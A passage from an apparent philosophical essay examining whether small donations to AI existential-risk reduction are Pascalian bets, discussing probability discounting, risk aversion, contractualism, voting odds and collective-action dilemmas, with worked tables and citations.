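She could avoid this problem by comparing all three options at once. AI safety's one-in-a-million chance then divides into two states, one in which half the money is enough and one in which all of it is needed. Each has a probability of one in 2 million, so she ignores both and buys bednets. But if the even split had not been available, she would have given everything to AI safety. Her choice between bednets and AI safety therefore depends on whether she could also split the money, even though she doesn't want to split it.

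Barrington points out further drawbacks of excluding unlikely states. A person who does so no longer cares whether an excluded danger is just below her threshold or a million times less likely, or whether it would kill one person or everybody. She would also refuse any bet on an excluded state, even one that cost a penny and had a one in 2 million chance of paying a trillion dollars.

### A small probability and a small shift

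Some of the critic's trouble comes from the way he describes the donor's choice. Tarsney distinguishes between a small probability of a good outcome and a small *difference* in the probability of an outcome that is already fairly likely. Here are two cases in which $10,000 has the same effect on the odds:

- Humanity is certain to die out unless the gift works, and it has one chance in 100 million of working.
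- Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and the gift raises it to 90.000001%.

Real donors to AI risk reduction are like voters in that they slightly change the probabilities of outcomes, none of which is improbable. A candidate in an election has some middling chance of winning, and one more vote raises it very slightly. Neither winning nor losing is improbable, with or without that vote.

Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds it fanatical to give up a sure benefit in the first case will feel the same about the second. That seems right for most critics of AI giving, who have never claimed that humanity is otherwise doomed. But under both naive discounting and tail discounting, the gift counts for nothing in the first case, because the chance of survival there is only one in 100 million, and counts in full in the second.

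State discounting can dismiss the gift in both cases, but only if the future is orderly enough for the three-column table to be accurate. Tarsney mentions in a footnote that it may not be. If small disturbances grow over time, as they do in the weather, any donation might change the course of the whole century, including who meets whom and which engineer has which idea. At a baseline risk of 10%, a change that thorough would have about a 9% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and about a 9% chance of causing one that otherwise wouldn't have. Both states are too probable for the critic to ignore, so the gift's slight advantage counts in full. The case against giving would then depend on how chaotic history is, which would be strange.

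The critic needs a rule about small shifts in probability that doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the states. Tarsney supplies one, called *quantile discounting*. To apply it, the donor arranges each option's possible outcomes along a line from worst to best, gives each outcome a length in proportion to its probability, and compares the two lines point by point. On the bednet line, the worst tenth is catastrophe and the rest is survival, with 2.4 more children saved at every point than on the AI line. On the AI line, the boundary between catastrophe and survival has moved by one part in 100 million. The AI gift is ahead only on that narrow strip, and bednets are ahead everywhere else. If one option is ahead only on a strip no wider than the threshold and the other is ahead almost everywhere else, the donor should choose the other under quantile discounting, however much is at stake on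 the strip.

Ignoring small differences in probability is the precise rule under which a donor would ignore AI risk work. A donor following it would reject the donation whatever the baseline risk and however large the future, and chaos doesn't change that result.

### Three small improvements that make everything worse

Tarsney proves that any rule of this kind leads to circular preferences. A small example contains the whole proof. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and a person ignores shifts in probability of up to one third. The numbers measure how good each outcome is.

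| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each row after A is the previous row with 1 added in every state and 4 then subtracted in one state. The subtraction is in state 1 for B, state 2 for C, and state 3 for D. Each step gives the person a sure improvement in exchange for a one-third chance of a large loss. She ignores chances of that size, so she prefers B to A, C to B, and D to C, even though D is worse than A in every state.

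The same problem arises at a lower threshold, but with a larger table. For a threshold of one in *n*, the table has *n* equally likely states and *n* steps. Each step adds 1 to every state and subtracts *n* + 1 from one state, a different one each time. After *n* steps, every state is worse by 1.

The argument needs only three premises besides the rule itself:

- *Acyclicity:* preferences don't run in a circle.
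- *Minimal dominance:* if one outcome is better than another, you should prefer getting the better one for certain to getting the worse one for certain.
- *No best outcome:* any outcome could be at least a little better.

(A matching argument about avoiding losses replaces the last premise with the claim that any outcome could be a little worse.) These premises are weaker than the assumptions behind the arguments for fanaticism in the previous section. They don't require unlimited utility, or a view about how distant planets affect a choice on Earth. Minimal dominance is about as safe as a principle can be, and an outcome could nearly always be a little better, for example if someone had one more pleasant afternoon. That leaves acyclicity as the easiest premise to attack, though it is usually among the least disputed principles in decision theory.

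The proof is awkward even for a critic who makes no claims about unlimited stakes and objects only to this particular gift. He thinks that saving 2.4 people for certain is better than a one in 100 million chance of saving 8.2 billion. Presumably he would say the same if the chance were of saving just over 240 million. In a version of the table with 100 million states, each step saves 2.4 more people in every state and loses just over 240 million in one state, a different one each time. If he judges each step as he judged the gift, he will take all 100 million steps. Together they save 240 million people in every state but lose 240 million plus another 2.4, so he ends up 2.4 lives worse off in every state than if he had taken none.

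He can avoid this by letting his answer depend on the baseline risk. For instance, he could ignore a one in 100 million shift in probability when a disaster is unlikely but not when it is nearly certain. He would then need a reason for treating the same shift differently, and he would have to admit that the objection to donating to AI risk reduction depends on the baseline risk after all.

Putting a ceiling on utility doesn't make the rule defensible. Someone who maximises the expected value of a bounded utility function never has circular preferences, so by Tarsney's proof she must sometimes prefer the small shift in probability to the sure improvement. She does so when a catastrophe is unlikely and the world is otherwise close to the ceiling, because a sure improvement then adds almost nothing. She would come closest to following the critic's rule if the world could reach the ceiling, for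 example if nothing counted beyond a trillion people with long and happy lives. Saving one more person in such a world would be worth nothing. Tarsney finds that view not at all plausible.

### Accepting the circle

The critic could keep his rule and accept that his preferences are circular. Tarsney doesn't rule this out, because the circles can be very long. If a person ignores only shifts below 10⁻¹⁵, her shortest circle could have 10¹⁵ steps, and anyone trying to exploit her would have to arrange that many trades. The critic needs a threshold of at least one in 100 million to dismiss the $10,000 gift. At that threshold, his shortest circle could have 100 million steps. Completing it at one trade a minute, day and night, would take 190 years, so he might reasonably decide that the circularity isn't urgent.

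Tarsney still regards circular preferences as a serious drawback, and the circles may not be as long as the critic hopes. Most people who ignore tiny chances intend to use expected value for larger ones. If the millionaire combines quantile discounting below one in a million with expected value above it, her circle returns, with three options and three steps. AI safety is ahead of bednets on a strip one in a million wide, which she counts, while the other two comparisons involve strips half as wide, which she ignores. The threshold itself produces this short cycle, because chances that she ignores separately add up to one that she counts.

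Tarsney shows that if ignoring small shifts in probability is untenable, people are obliged to act on them only in a weak sense. Suppose a person can rank any two options and her rankings are transitive. Then in the example with three states, she must prefer A to B, or B to C, or C to D, so at some point she turns down a sure improvement to avoid a small chance of a large loss. But the argument doesn't establish which of these preferences she must have, and even a person with a ceiling on utility meets the requirement. It therefore falls well short of proving fanaticism, and it doesn't directly settle what to do with an actual $10,000.

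Tarsney suggests giving up the assumption that a person can rank any two options. She may have no preference between a sure improvement and a small shift, without thinking them equally good. In the example, she might start with only one firm preference, for A over D. If offered B in place of A, she may take it, and from then on she treats B as at least as good as A. She may then swap B for C. But she refuses to swap C for D, because her past choices commit her to thinking C at least as good as A, and she prefers A to D. She has acted like the critic for as long as she could without ending up worse off for certain.

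The trades she may accept now depend on what she did earlier, which is a little odd. Someone else who was given C without trading for it could exchange it for D. But her preferences are not circular, and no series of trades takes her from A down to D. Tarsney grants that being as cautious as consistency permits might be unreasonable, and says the only reason he has given to prefer this view to fanaticism is that fanaticism is hard to believe.

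If Tarsney is right, premise (3) of the critics' argument is too strong, because it says that people *should* refuse such bets. On his view, people *may* refuse or accept them, so neither the donor who buys bednets nor the donor who gives to AI safety makes a mistake. That is a reasonable defence for someone who doesn't want to give to AI safety, but a critic can't use it to tell others that they shouldn't.

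### Attempts to repair discounting

Defenders of discounting have known for some time that they can't simply ignore every probability below a threshold. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, considers lotteries in which every outcome is improbable, such as a draw with ten million equally likely prizes. Nobody should ignore all the prizes, so discounters need a procedure for deciding which small probabilities to keep. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either gives fanatical verdicts as bad as those it was meant to prevent or produces circular preferences. Of the rules above, tail discounting gives fanatical verdicts and quantile discounting produces circular preferences.

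Monton and Nicholas J. J. Smith, who also defends ignoring small probabilities, say that a person facing repeated risks should judge her own similar choices together. If the total probability reaches the threshold, she shouldn't ignore any part of it. This is a sensible way to handle seatbelts, and it stops the descent from A to D when the offers arrive one after another and she can commit in advance. But Tarsney's circle is in her preferences, so it remains when she is offered all four options at once. There is then no series of choices to add up, and whichever option she picks, she still prefers another.

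A reader of Kosonen's interview offered a more modest defence of ignoring small probabilities. As a child, the reader believed that accidentally breaking an atom would set off a nuclear explosion, and might have put a great deal of effort into not moving. The reader argued that people are bad at assigning tiny probabilities, so dismissing them altogether is a good habit. This advice is hard to fault for far-fetched fears, but it doesn't extend easily to a donor who reaches her tiny probability by dividing a larger one.

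The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* contains the most detailed attempt to rebuild the rule. Its author makes three changes.

The first is to combine neighbouring outcomes before discounting. If a prize could be any amount between zero and one, each exact amount has a probability of zero, but a range of amounts can be likely enough to count. The author treats repeated trades the same way. When the devil offers her trades, the discounter ignores small cuts in her chance of winning until they add up to the threshold, and then she counts them all. She stops trading when her chance of winning becomes negligible.

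The paper then replaces the sharp threshold with a discount that grows smoothly as the chance shrinks, so that a chance just above the cutoff is worth almost nothing instead of its full value. This removes the sudden jump at the threshold, but not the millionaire's circle if she applies the discount to each pair of options separately. As long as halving a small chance more than halves its weight, the whole chance will be worth taking for some stakes when neither half is.

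The last change is a limit on which outcomes may be combined. The author imagines a person who ignores chances below one in a million, has one unit of value for certain, and can swap it for either of these:

- *Prospect A:* ten million units with probability one in 1.5 million, and one unit with probability one in 1.5 million.
- *Prospect B:* ten million units with probability one in 1.5 million, and nine million units with probability one in 1.5 million.

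Both prospects offer about 1.3 chances in a million of winning something, so if she combines the prizes freely, both are worth taking. But prospect A gets over the threshold only because she has averaged a trivial prize with an enormous one. The author therefore suggests combining outcomes only if their values are close enough, for instance within a factor of ten. Prospect A is then worthless, and prospect B is still worth about 12.7 units.

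This limit leads to another violation of statewise dominance. Suppose the prizes are ten million units and one million units, each with probability one in 1.5 million. They are exactly a factor of ten apart, so she combines them, and the prospect is worth about 7.3 units. If the larger prize grows by one unit, the two are no longer close enough to combine, so she ignores each of them and the improved prospect is worth nothing. With a gradual limit, the value would fall less abruptly, but at some point a bigger prize would still make the prospect worse.

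The author concedes that discounting fails in a different case, a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last. No two prizes are close enough in value to combine, so the discounter ignores them all. The author replies that no theory handles this lottery well, since its expected value is far from most of the prizes, and that critics who need such an extreme counterexample haven't found much wrong with discounting. That is a fair reply about the lottery, but the example with one extra unit is much less extreme.

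Commenters had more trouble with which risks to count together. One imagined a person who will travel 250 miles by car and 250 by bicycle in her whole life. Each risk is below her threshold but the total is above it, and the commenter asked whether she needs both a seatbelt and a helmet, or neither. The author was inclined to group all decisions that might kill her. The commenter then imagined eight billion people who each accept a one in a million chance of agony to avoid a trivial inconvenience. About 8,000 of them will suffer, and everyone agrees that this is worse than eight billion inconveniences, though nobody broke the rule. The author was willing to call the 8,000 unlucky, but much less willing if each person's inconvenience would have protected someone else. A gift to AI safety mostly protects other people, so this exception covers nearly everything the critic wanted to rule out.

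The author doesn't think the repaired rule weakens the case for reducing existential risk much. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's lower bounds, the chance that $1 billion makes a difference seems far too large to ignore, and the author would count a small donation as part of the larger effort. The rule matters more for projects that barely reduce the risk. If the future could hold 10²⁴ people, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, then maximising expected value favours spending $4,000 on any project that reduces the risk by more than one in 10²⁴ over a bednet programme that saves one life for the same cost. A discounter would switch to bednets long before the reduction became that small. The author is comfortable ignoring a researcher whose work reduces the risk by one in 10²⁰, which is a trillion times less than the central guess for a $10,000 gift.

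One commenter accepted this grouping for seatbelts but not for donations. The commenter argued that a driver's choice today affects her own later trips, but a donor has no comparable influence over what everyone else does about existential risk.

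## Wanting one's own gift to make a difference

The rules in the previous section all tell the donor to ignore something. But a donor can count every chance and still object that her $10,000 will almost certainly achieve nothing. Because she wants to have actually helped somebody, she gives the one in 100 million chance of success less weight than she would if she were maximizing expected value, though still some. Most critics of AI giving may have had this objection in mind, and it is harder to refute than a threshold rule.

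*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) calls this attitude difference-making risk aversion. A person is averse to risk in some quantity if she prefers a certain amount of it to a gamble with the same average, such as $100 for sure over an even chance of $50 or $150. Here the quantity is the difference she makes, meaning how much better the world turns out than if she had done nothing. She could instead be averse to risk in how good the world is as a whole. People who turn down AI giving as too risky seldom say which they mean, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

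### Caution about the gift and caution about the world

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility makes the contrast easy to calculate. In this theory, the value of a gamble with two possible results is the value of the worse result plus *r*(*p*) times the difference between the two values, where *p* is the probability of the better result. Expected value uses *r*(*p*) = *p*. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives an even chance a weight of only a quarter.

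Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, 8.2 billion lives are at stake, and the gift adds one in 100 million to the chance of survival.

- *Applied to her own difference:* the worse result is that she saves nobody, and the better one is that she saves 8.2 billion people, with probability 10⁻⁸. The gift is worth (10⁻⁸)² × 8.2 billion, which is less than a millionth of a life.
- *Applied to the world:* the worse result is a catastrophe, and the gift raises the probability of the better one from 0.9 to 0.90000001. The squared probability rises by about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, so the gift is worth about 148 lives.

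With no weighting, the AI gift is worth 82 lives, while bednets save about 2.4. Caution about the difference she herself makes reduces the AI gift's value to almost nothing, while caution about how the world turns out nearly doubles it. The increase makes sense, since cautious people usually pay more than others to avoid a disaster.

Greaves and colleagues note that caution about the world doesn't always favour the gift. With this weighting, caution favours the gift only if humanity is more likely than not to survive. At a 10% chance of survival, the gift is worth 16 lives, and below about 1.5% it is worth less than a gift to bednets.

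The result for the difference her own gift makes depends heavily on how she weights very small probabilities. If *r*(*p*) = *p*¹·², an even chance counts as 44%, and the gift is worth 2.1 lives, which is less than bednets achieve. Using *r*(*p*) = (*p* + *p*²)/2 is more cautious about an even chance, which counts as 37.5%, yet the gift is then worth 41 lives, far more than bednets achieve. So a donor who knows that she dislikes ordinary gambles still doesn't know how much to discount a chance of one in 100 million.

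This attitude has some advantages over the rules for ignoring small chances. If a donor compares each option with doing nothing, her preferences don't form a cycle, and when she acts alone, she never prefers an option that turns out worse in every state.

### Whether such a donor cares about the beneficiaries

Greaves and colleagues argue that these preferences conflict with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. In one of their examples, with numbers chosen to fit the squared weighting, a coin toss decides how many people survive a flood. The donor can do nothing or choose one of two rescue plans.

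| | Survivors if heads | Survivors if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Plan A | 20 | 10 |
| Plan B | 10 | 25 |

Plan A saves 10 extra people whichever way the coin lands. Plan B saves nobody extra on heads and 25 on tails, which the donor values at ¼ × 25, or 6.25 lives, so she chooses plan A. But plan A gives an even chance of 10 or 20 survivors, and plan B gives an even chance of 10 or 25. Anyone who cares only about how many people survive should therefore choose plan B, no matter how cautious they are.

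Their other main argument involves two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can fund a safe project, which saves two lives but does some harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the risky projects will succeed. With the squared weighting, each donor values a risky project at one life, so both choose the safe one. If each safe project's harm is as bad as losing half a life, the two together do as much good as saving three lives, while the two risky projects would certainly have saved four. (This resembles an each-we dilemma, but the group does worse by the standard of lives saved, not by each donor's own standard.) Donors to AI safety could make the same mistake if they avoid two rival lines of research, exactly one of which will work.

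A similar problem affects donors who dislike unknown odds. Suppose one donor saves lives if a black ball is drawn from an urn, and another saves lives if a red ball is drawn. They can bet on an urn with equal numbers of each colour, or on one with an unknown mix that saves slightly more lives per win. If both choose the unknown mix, one of them is sure to win, so the group knows how many lives it will save. But donors who avoid unknown odds in their own results will choose the equal mix and save fewer people.

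These examples show that a donor who refuses the AI gift because it probably won't make a difference isn't thinking only of the people she could help. Tarsney suspects that this focus on making a difference ourselves is why people think of existential risk work in terms of tiny probabilities instead of small shifts. The examples don't show that buying bednets is a mistake. Plan B is at least as likely as plan A to reach any given number of survivors, but the AI gift has no such advantage over bednets.

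The attitude also gives strange advice if history is chaotic. Suppose, as in the previous section, that any donation has about a 9% chance of preventing a catastrophe and about a 9% chance of causing one. That applies to bednets as much as to AI safety. The worst result is now a loss of 8.2 billion lives, and the squared weighting gives

8.2 billion × (−1 + 0.91² + 0.09²),

or a loss of about 1.3 billion lives for either gift. A donor this anxious to do good would do nothing at all.

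### The appeal to a meaningful life

The best defence of the preference is that people reasonably want their lives to mean something. A donor whose bednets save two children has done something significant, but if she gives to AI safety and it changes nothing, she has given up $10,000 worth of comfort without achieving anything. Monton uses this kind of reasoning to argue that altruists shouldn't maximise expected value in Pascalian cases.

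Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains a lot of real giving, and they don't claim that every good motive is benevolent. They answer that most of these donors hoped to find meaning *by* being benevolent. It is hard to see how a donor's life becomes more meaningful in that way if she chooses what is worse for the people she meant to help. They compare her to a man who hopes a landslide is severe so that he can rescue six people instead of two, even though 14 people would die instead of one.

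That answer is convincing against a donor who says she is trying to do the most good, but less so against one who says openly that she would like to have saved a child. The money is hers, and few people would blame her for wanting that. But her wish gives only her a reason to buy bednets, so it can't support premise (3), which is about what people in general should refuse.

### How the attitude changes the ranking of causes

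In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy calculated the effect of several kinds of risk aversion. She modelled four hypothetical projects to reduce catastrophic and existential risk. The "bold" projects have a larger average effect than the "careful" ones, but are less likely to work and more likely to do harm. The long-term versions assume benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years, and the shorter-term ones 100 to 1,000 years.

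The scores below are powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000 spent, and a score of −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm. The scores are best compared within a column, because the units change with the type of risk aversion.

| Use of $1,000 | No risk aversion | Averse to failing to prevent a catastrophe, or causing one | Averse to uncertainty about how far the risk falls | Averse to the worst states of the world |
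|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, bold | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Long-term, careful | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Shorter-term, bold | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Shorter-term, careful | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Malaria bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second column of scores, a moderate aversion to making no difference turns all four projects from better than bednets to worse than doing nothing. Suppose you must choose between saving 10 people for certain and some chance of saving 1,000. Expected value favours the gamble once the chance exceeds 1%. If you would insist on at least 3%, your aversion is milder than moderate, but Rethink Priorities finds that you still wouldn't want to fund any of the four.

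The negative scores come from the possibility of harm. A gift that can only help or do nothing never scores below zero, however cautious the donor is. These projects score below zero because each might cause a catastrophe, and a donor who is averse to risk in the difference she makes gives that possibility extra weight.

The next column assumes that lowering the risk is valuable in itself, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened. The careful projects then keep their full scores even with a strong aversion to uncertainty, and only the bold ones turn negative. This assumption seems reasonable, since someone who fits smoke alarms makes a house safer even if it never catches fire. Likewise, if a gift lowers everyone's risk by one in 100 million, the donor has certainly made a difference, though a very small one for each person.

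Duffy mentions a third way to count, in which a gift matters if it is a necessary part of a set of projects that together prevent a catastrophe, but she leaves it out because it is hard to model. Many of her inputs are guesses, so the exact scores matter less than how sharply they change with the donor's attitude. Like the worked example, the last column shows that caution about the world needn't count against reducing existential risk.

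Rethink Priorities now allows that a donor may be unsure which attitude to risk to take. For a fund it launched in May 2026, it scores the options under eight attitudes to risk, from neutral to strongly averse to harm, and combines several moral views. The options include an AI safety fund and funds for global health and farm animals.

### Justifying the gift to each person

A critic can also object to the gift on behalf of the child who goes without a net, whatever the donor wants. The best-known theory behind this objection is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. It holds that an act is wrong if you can't justify it to each person it affects, and that people can object only on their own behalf, without adding their complaints together.

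In Scanlon's example, a technician called Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Saving him means interrupting the broadcast of the World Cup final for ten minutes. We should save him no matter how many millions are watching, because no single viewer's loss is comparable to his.

In Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets), Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author extend this to risk. They measure a person's claim by how much your help improves her prospects. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 saves two lives in expectation and helping Amy saves half a life, but on this measure her claim is fifty times stronger than any of theirs, so you should probably help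 Amy.

The donor's choice has the same structure. Suppose her nets protect 5,000 people, so that each person's risk of death falls by about one in 2,000. The AI gift lowers each person's risk by one in 100 million, so anyone's claim to it is much weaker than a net recipient's claim to the nets. The gap narrows if nobody knows who will get the nets. If they could go to any of 20 million young children, saving the same 2.4 lives lowers each child's risk by only one in 8 million, about 12 times the reduction from the AI gift.

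A donor might reply that she should think about the people who would actually die, whoever they turn out to be. That works for some risks. In Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a cheap pill protects 100 million people who each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease. If their risks are independent, the pill will save about 5,000 of them, and you can justify it to them. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone together or not happen at all. The gift can't be expected to save any particular number of people, so the donor can only appeal to the complaints of 8.2 billion people, each heavily discounted.

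*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) applies this to a philanthropist who can either save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk to a country of 100 million people, saving 50 lives in expectation. Theories that limit how far different people's claims can be added together favour the ten patients, even though the research would reduce each citizen's risk by fifty times as much as the donor's $10,000 would.

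Fischer and his co-author concede that work on AI risk would take priority even under contractualism if the danger and the reduction in it were both large enough. A government programme could meet that condition. Shulman and Thornley's measures would lower each American's risk by about one in 1,800, roughly the same reduction that the nets give each of the 5,000 people. A $10,000 gift can't meet the condition on any of the estimates above.

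### Volcanoes and other shared dangers

This argument also counts against many projects that nearly everyone supports. Curran gives the example of a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project would protect them, but the money could instead save Donald, a patient who is otherwise certain to die. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, yet contractualism favours Donald. The same reasoning counts against climate policy and efforts to prevent wars whenever each contribution lowers each person's risk only slightly.

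A commenter on Fischer's post describes a case that is even worse for the version based on each person's prospects. One missile is certain to kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and another is certain to kill 1,000 people somewhere in the world's large cities. You can stop only one. No city dweller has a high chance of being among the 1,000, so this version implies that Bob has the strongest claim and you should save him. The same reasoning could imply that a donor should spend a fortune on one identified patient instead of buying nets.

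Fischer calls this problem bad but not a dealbreaker. He thinks every moral theory has problems, and that people who insist on perfect consistency almost always end up accepting implications he finds horrifying. He therefore prefers to consult several theories. He concludes only that anyone who gives contractualism some credence probably shouldn't put all her money into existential risk. That is reasonable advice for dividing up a large budget, but it doesn't settle what she should do with the next $10,000.

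Curran tries to defend disaster protection by judging whole programmes. One engineering project will probably never save anybody, but natural disasters happen often enough that a long programme of projects can be expected to save lives, and its managers can justify it to the people it would save. She thinks catastrophic risks are different because even a whole programme may never save anyone.

Whether AI is different in this way depends on the baseline risk and on how much of it people can remove. If the risk is 10% and the whole field removes a tenth of it, the field's work has a 1% chance of saving anyone, and Curran's distinction holds. If the risk were 60% and a worldwide effort could remove nine tenths of it, that effort would have a 54% chance of saving everyone alive, and each of them would have a strong claim to it. The donor would still need a reason to judge her $10,000 as part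 of that effort instead of on its own.

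## Many small contributions taken together

Voting is a familiar example of a small act judged as part of a larger effort. Votes collectively decide who governs, although a single vote almost never changes the outcome, and few people consider voting a Pascalian bet.

### The chance of deciding an election

In a US presidential election, one vote changes the outcome only if the voter's state would otherwise be tied and that state decides who wins the electoral college. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) calculated the chance of this from state forecasts a week before the 2008 election. It was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter. The average voter's chance was not far from the central guess of 1 in 100 million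 for a $10,000 gift to AI safety.

In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Neyman (2024) estimated that an extra vote had a 1 in 3 million chance of changing the winner if cast in Pennsylvania, and a 1 in 6 million chance if cast in a typical swing state. He explained that the chance is well below 1 in 100,000, even though fewer than 100,000 votes had decided recent elections, because one more vote would not have changed those results and the next election may not be so close. He also guessed that a campaign could win an extra swing-state vote for $1,000, which would give $10,000 about a 1 in 600,000 chance of changing who becomes president.

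Toby Ord's short proof, which Gelman (2024) discusses in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, shows why the chances are about this size. Suppose the probability distribution for the favourite's share of the vote has a single peak above one half. With *n* voters, the underdog's chance of winning, *p*, is spread over about *n*/2 possible results below one half, and an exact tie is at least as likely as the average result in that range. The chance of a tie is therefore at least about 2*p*/*n*. If there are 100 million voters and the underdog has a 25% chance of winning, the chance of a tie is at least about 1 in 200 million.

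The stakes also grow with the size of the electorate, so the expected benefit of a vote doesn't shrink as the country gets bigger. If the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth $500, which is a good return on an hour at the polling station. As Hedden points out in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, a voter should discount this benefit if she might be wrong about who is better. If she is 75% confident, and a mistake would do as much harm as a good choice does good, the expected benefit falls by half, to $250.

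The proof covers only a single election in which votes decide the result. Fewer than 20 million people vote for president in California, but Gelman notes that a tie there is far less likely than one in 20 million because the underdog has almost no chance. One of his readers imagined learning that foreign agents controlled the voting machines, which would reduce a voter's chance of changing the result to zero. A donor to AI safety faces the same kind of doubt, since the outcome may depend on things money can't influence.

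Voting is also weaker evidence about how people treat small chances than it first appears. Millions of people vote in states where the result is certain, and Gelman doesn't think people vote because of calculations like these. The estimates show that it can be reasonable to vote for a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, but they don't show that many people vote for that reason. Voting also takes an hour, which is a much smaller sacrifice than donating $10,000.

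### Chickens, T-shirts and thresholds

One reader in 2022 objected that extinction is all or nothing, so a contribution counts only if it moves the total effort past some threshold. Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades. Derek Parfit held that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Shelly Kagan tried to show that expected value alone solves the problem.

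Hedden examines Kagan's example of buying a chicken from a factory farm. Farms don't raise one more bird for each one sold. Suppose they raise them in batches of 1,000, so that about one purchase in 1,000 triggers another batch. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last batch then has a one in 1,000 chance of causing 1,000 more to be raised. The expected effect is one more chicken, the same as if every purchase caused one to be raised.

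The same reasoning applies if survival depends on total spending reaching a threshold. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the threshold lies within the next $10 billion of spending, with every point in that range equally likely. A $10,000 gift covers a millionth of the range, so it has one chance in 100 million of reaching the threshold. With a threshold, each gift is less likely to make a difference but makes a larger one if it does, and its expected value is unchanged.

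Mark Budolfson thinks this reasoning fails when people know something about where the threshold is. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers, and sells the rest to a neighbour as stove fuel, at almost no loss. Richard will print more next month only if he sells over 18,000. If you buy a shirt, your purchase has virtually no chance of taking him past 18,000. Your expected effect on production is close to zero, even though Richard prints more than one shirt, on average, for each one a customer buys. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain many such buffers.

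Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, and that rarer effects are usually larger. Lower profits this year may also make some farmers leave the business later. To be confident that a purchase has almost no expected effect, you need to know roughly where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy. Budolfson's story includes both facts, but even industry experts don't know them for the world's chicken market. Hedden concedes that no argument can guarantee the result regardless of the evidence, and that someone who knew she was far from a threshold could have no reason to contribute.

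AI donors do know about one buffer, which is that a small gift may only replace money from Coefficient Giving, much as Richard's neighbour takes the unsold shirts. Budolfson's objection is therefore a good reason to look for projects that large funders have missed. It is much less convincing as a claim about the whole field, because nobody knows how much safety work would be enough.

Some joint harms don't seem to have a threshold. In Parfit's case of the harmless torturers, each of many people flips a switch that raises the voltage through a victim by too little for him to notice. Together they cause him agony. Hedden argues that at least one switch must make the pain worse, whether or not the victim can tell. If each switch left his pain exactly the same, he would be in no more pain after the last switch than before the first.

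Hedden doesn't think this settles every case, because two outcomes can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal either. A long series of steps could then lead from a good outcome to a bad one without any step making things worse. He therefore adds a rule for choosing between such outcomes, which can still require people to do their part. Donors trying to prevent extinction need this rule less, because everyone's death is plainly worse than survival.

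Julia Nefsky, who also criticised Kagan, thinks people who look for a decisive act miss the main reason to contribute. On her view, your vote can help elect the better candidate even if that candidate wins by thousands, because when you cast it the candidate still needs votes and may not get enough. A donor could say the same about AI safety while it remains uncertain whether a catastrophe will happen and whether enough people will work to prevent it. This explains why the donor might have a reason to give, but not how strong that reason is compared with the reason to save two or three children. Bednet donors can make the same argument, since they contribute to a campaign against malaria that still needs money.

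### An asteroid that everybody ignores

Kagan's argument works only for people who count every chance, however small. Kosonen asks what happens when everybody ignores the small ones.

In her example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless somebody stops it. There are many defence systems, each of which costs a little to use and has only a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid. Suppose there are 50 million, each with an independent one in 10 million chance. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But if every operator ignores probabilities below one in a million, each sees a certain cost and no benefit in firing, so nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

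Parfit called this kind of situation an each-we dilemma, in which everybody follows the theory correctly but the group does worse by the theory's own standard. The operators all want the same thing, so selfishness isn't the cause. Ignoring unlikely outcomes instead of unlikely states doesn't help either. Kosonen describes a second version with many asteroids, each very unlikely to hit, and operators who can each aim at only one. Every operator ignores her own asteroid, even though at least one will probably hit.

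Theories that count every chance, however small, can also produce bad joint results. Hedden imagines infinitely many people, each with a switch. If finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. No single flip can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so expected value gives nobody a reason to leave her switch alone. Producing an each-we dilemma may therefore not be enough to reject a theory. But going wrong with 50 million operators or an ordinary electorate seems a more serious problem than going wrong with infinitely many switches.

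Kosonen says people who ignore small probabilities must accept *collective difference-making* to avoid these dilemmas. They must take other people's choices into account and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She considers two ways they could do this. They could lower their thresholds until no dilemma arises, or add up the chances everybody faces and ignore none of them if the total is large enough.

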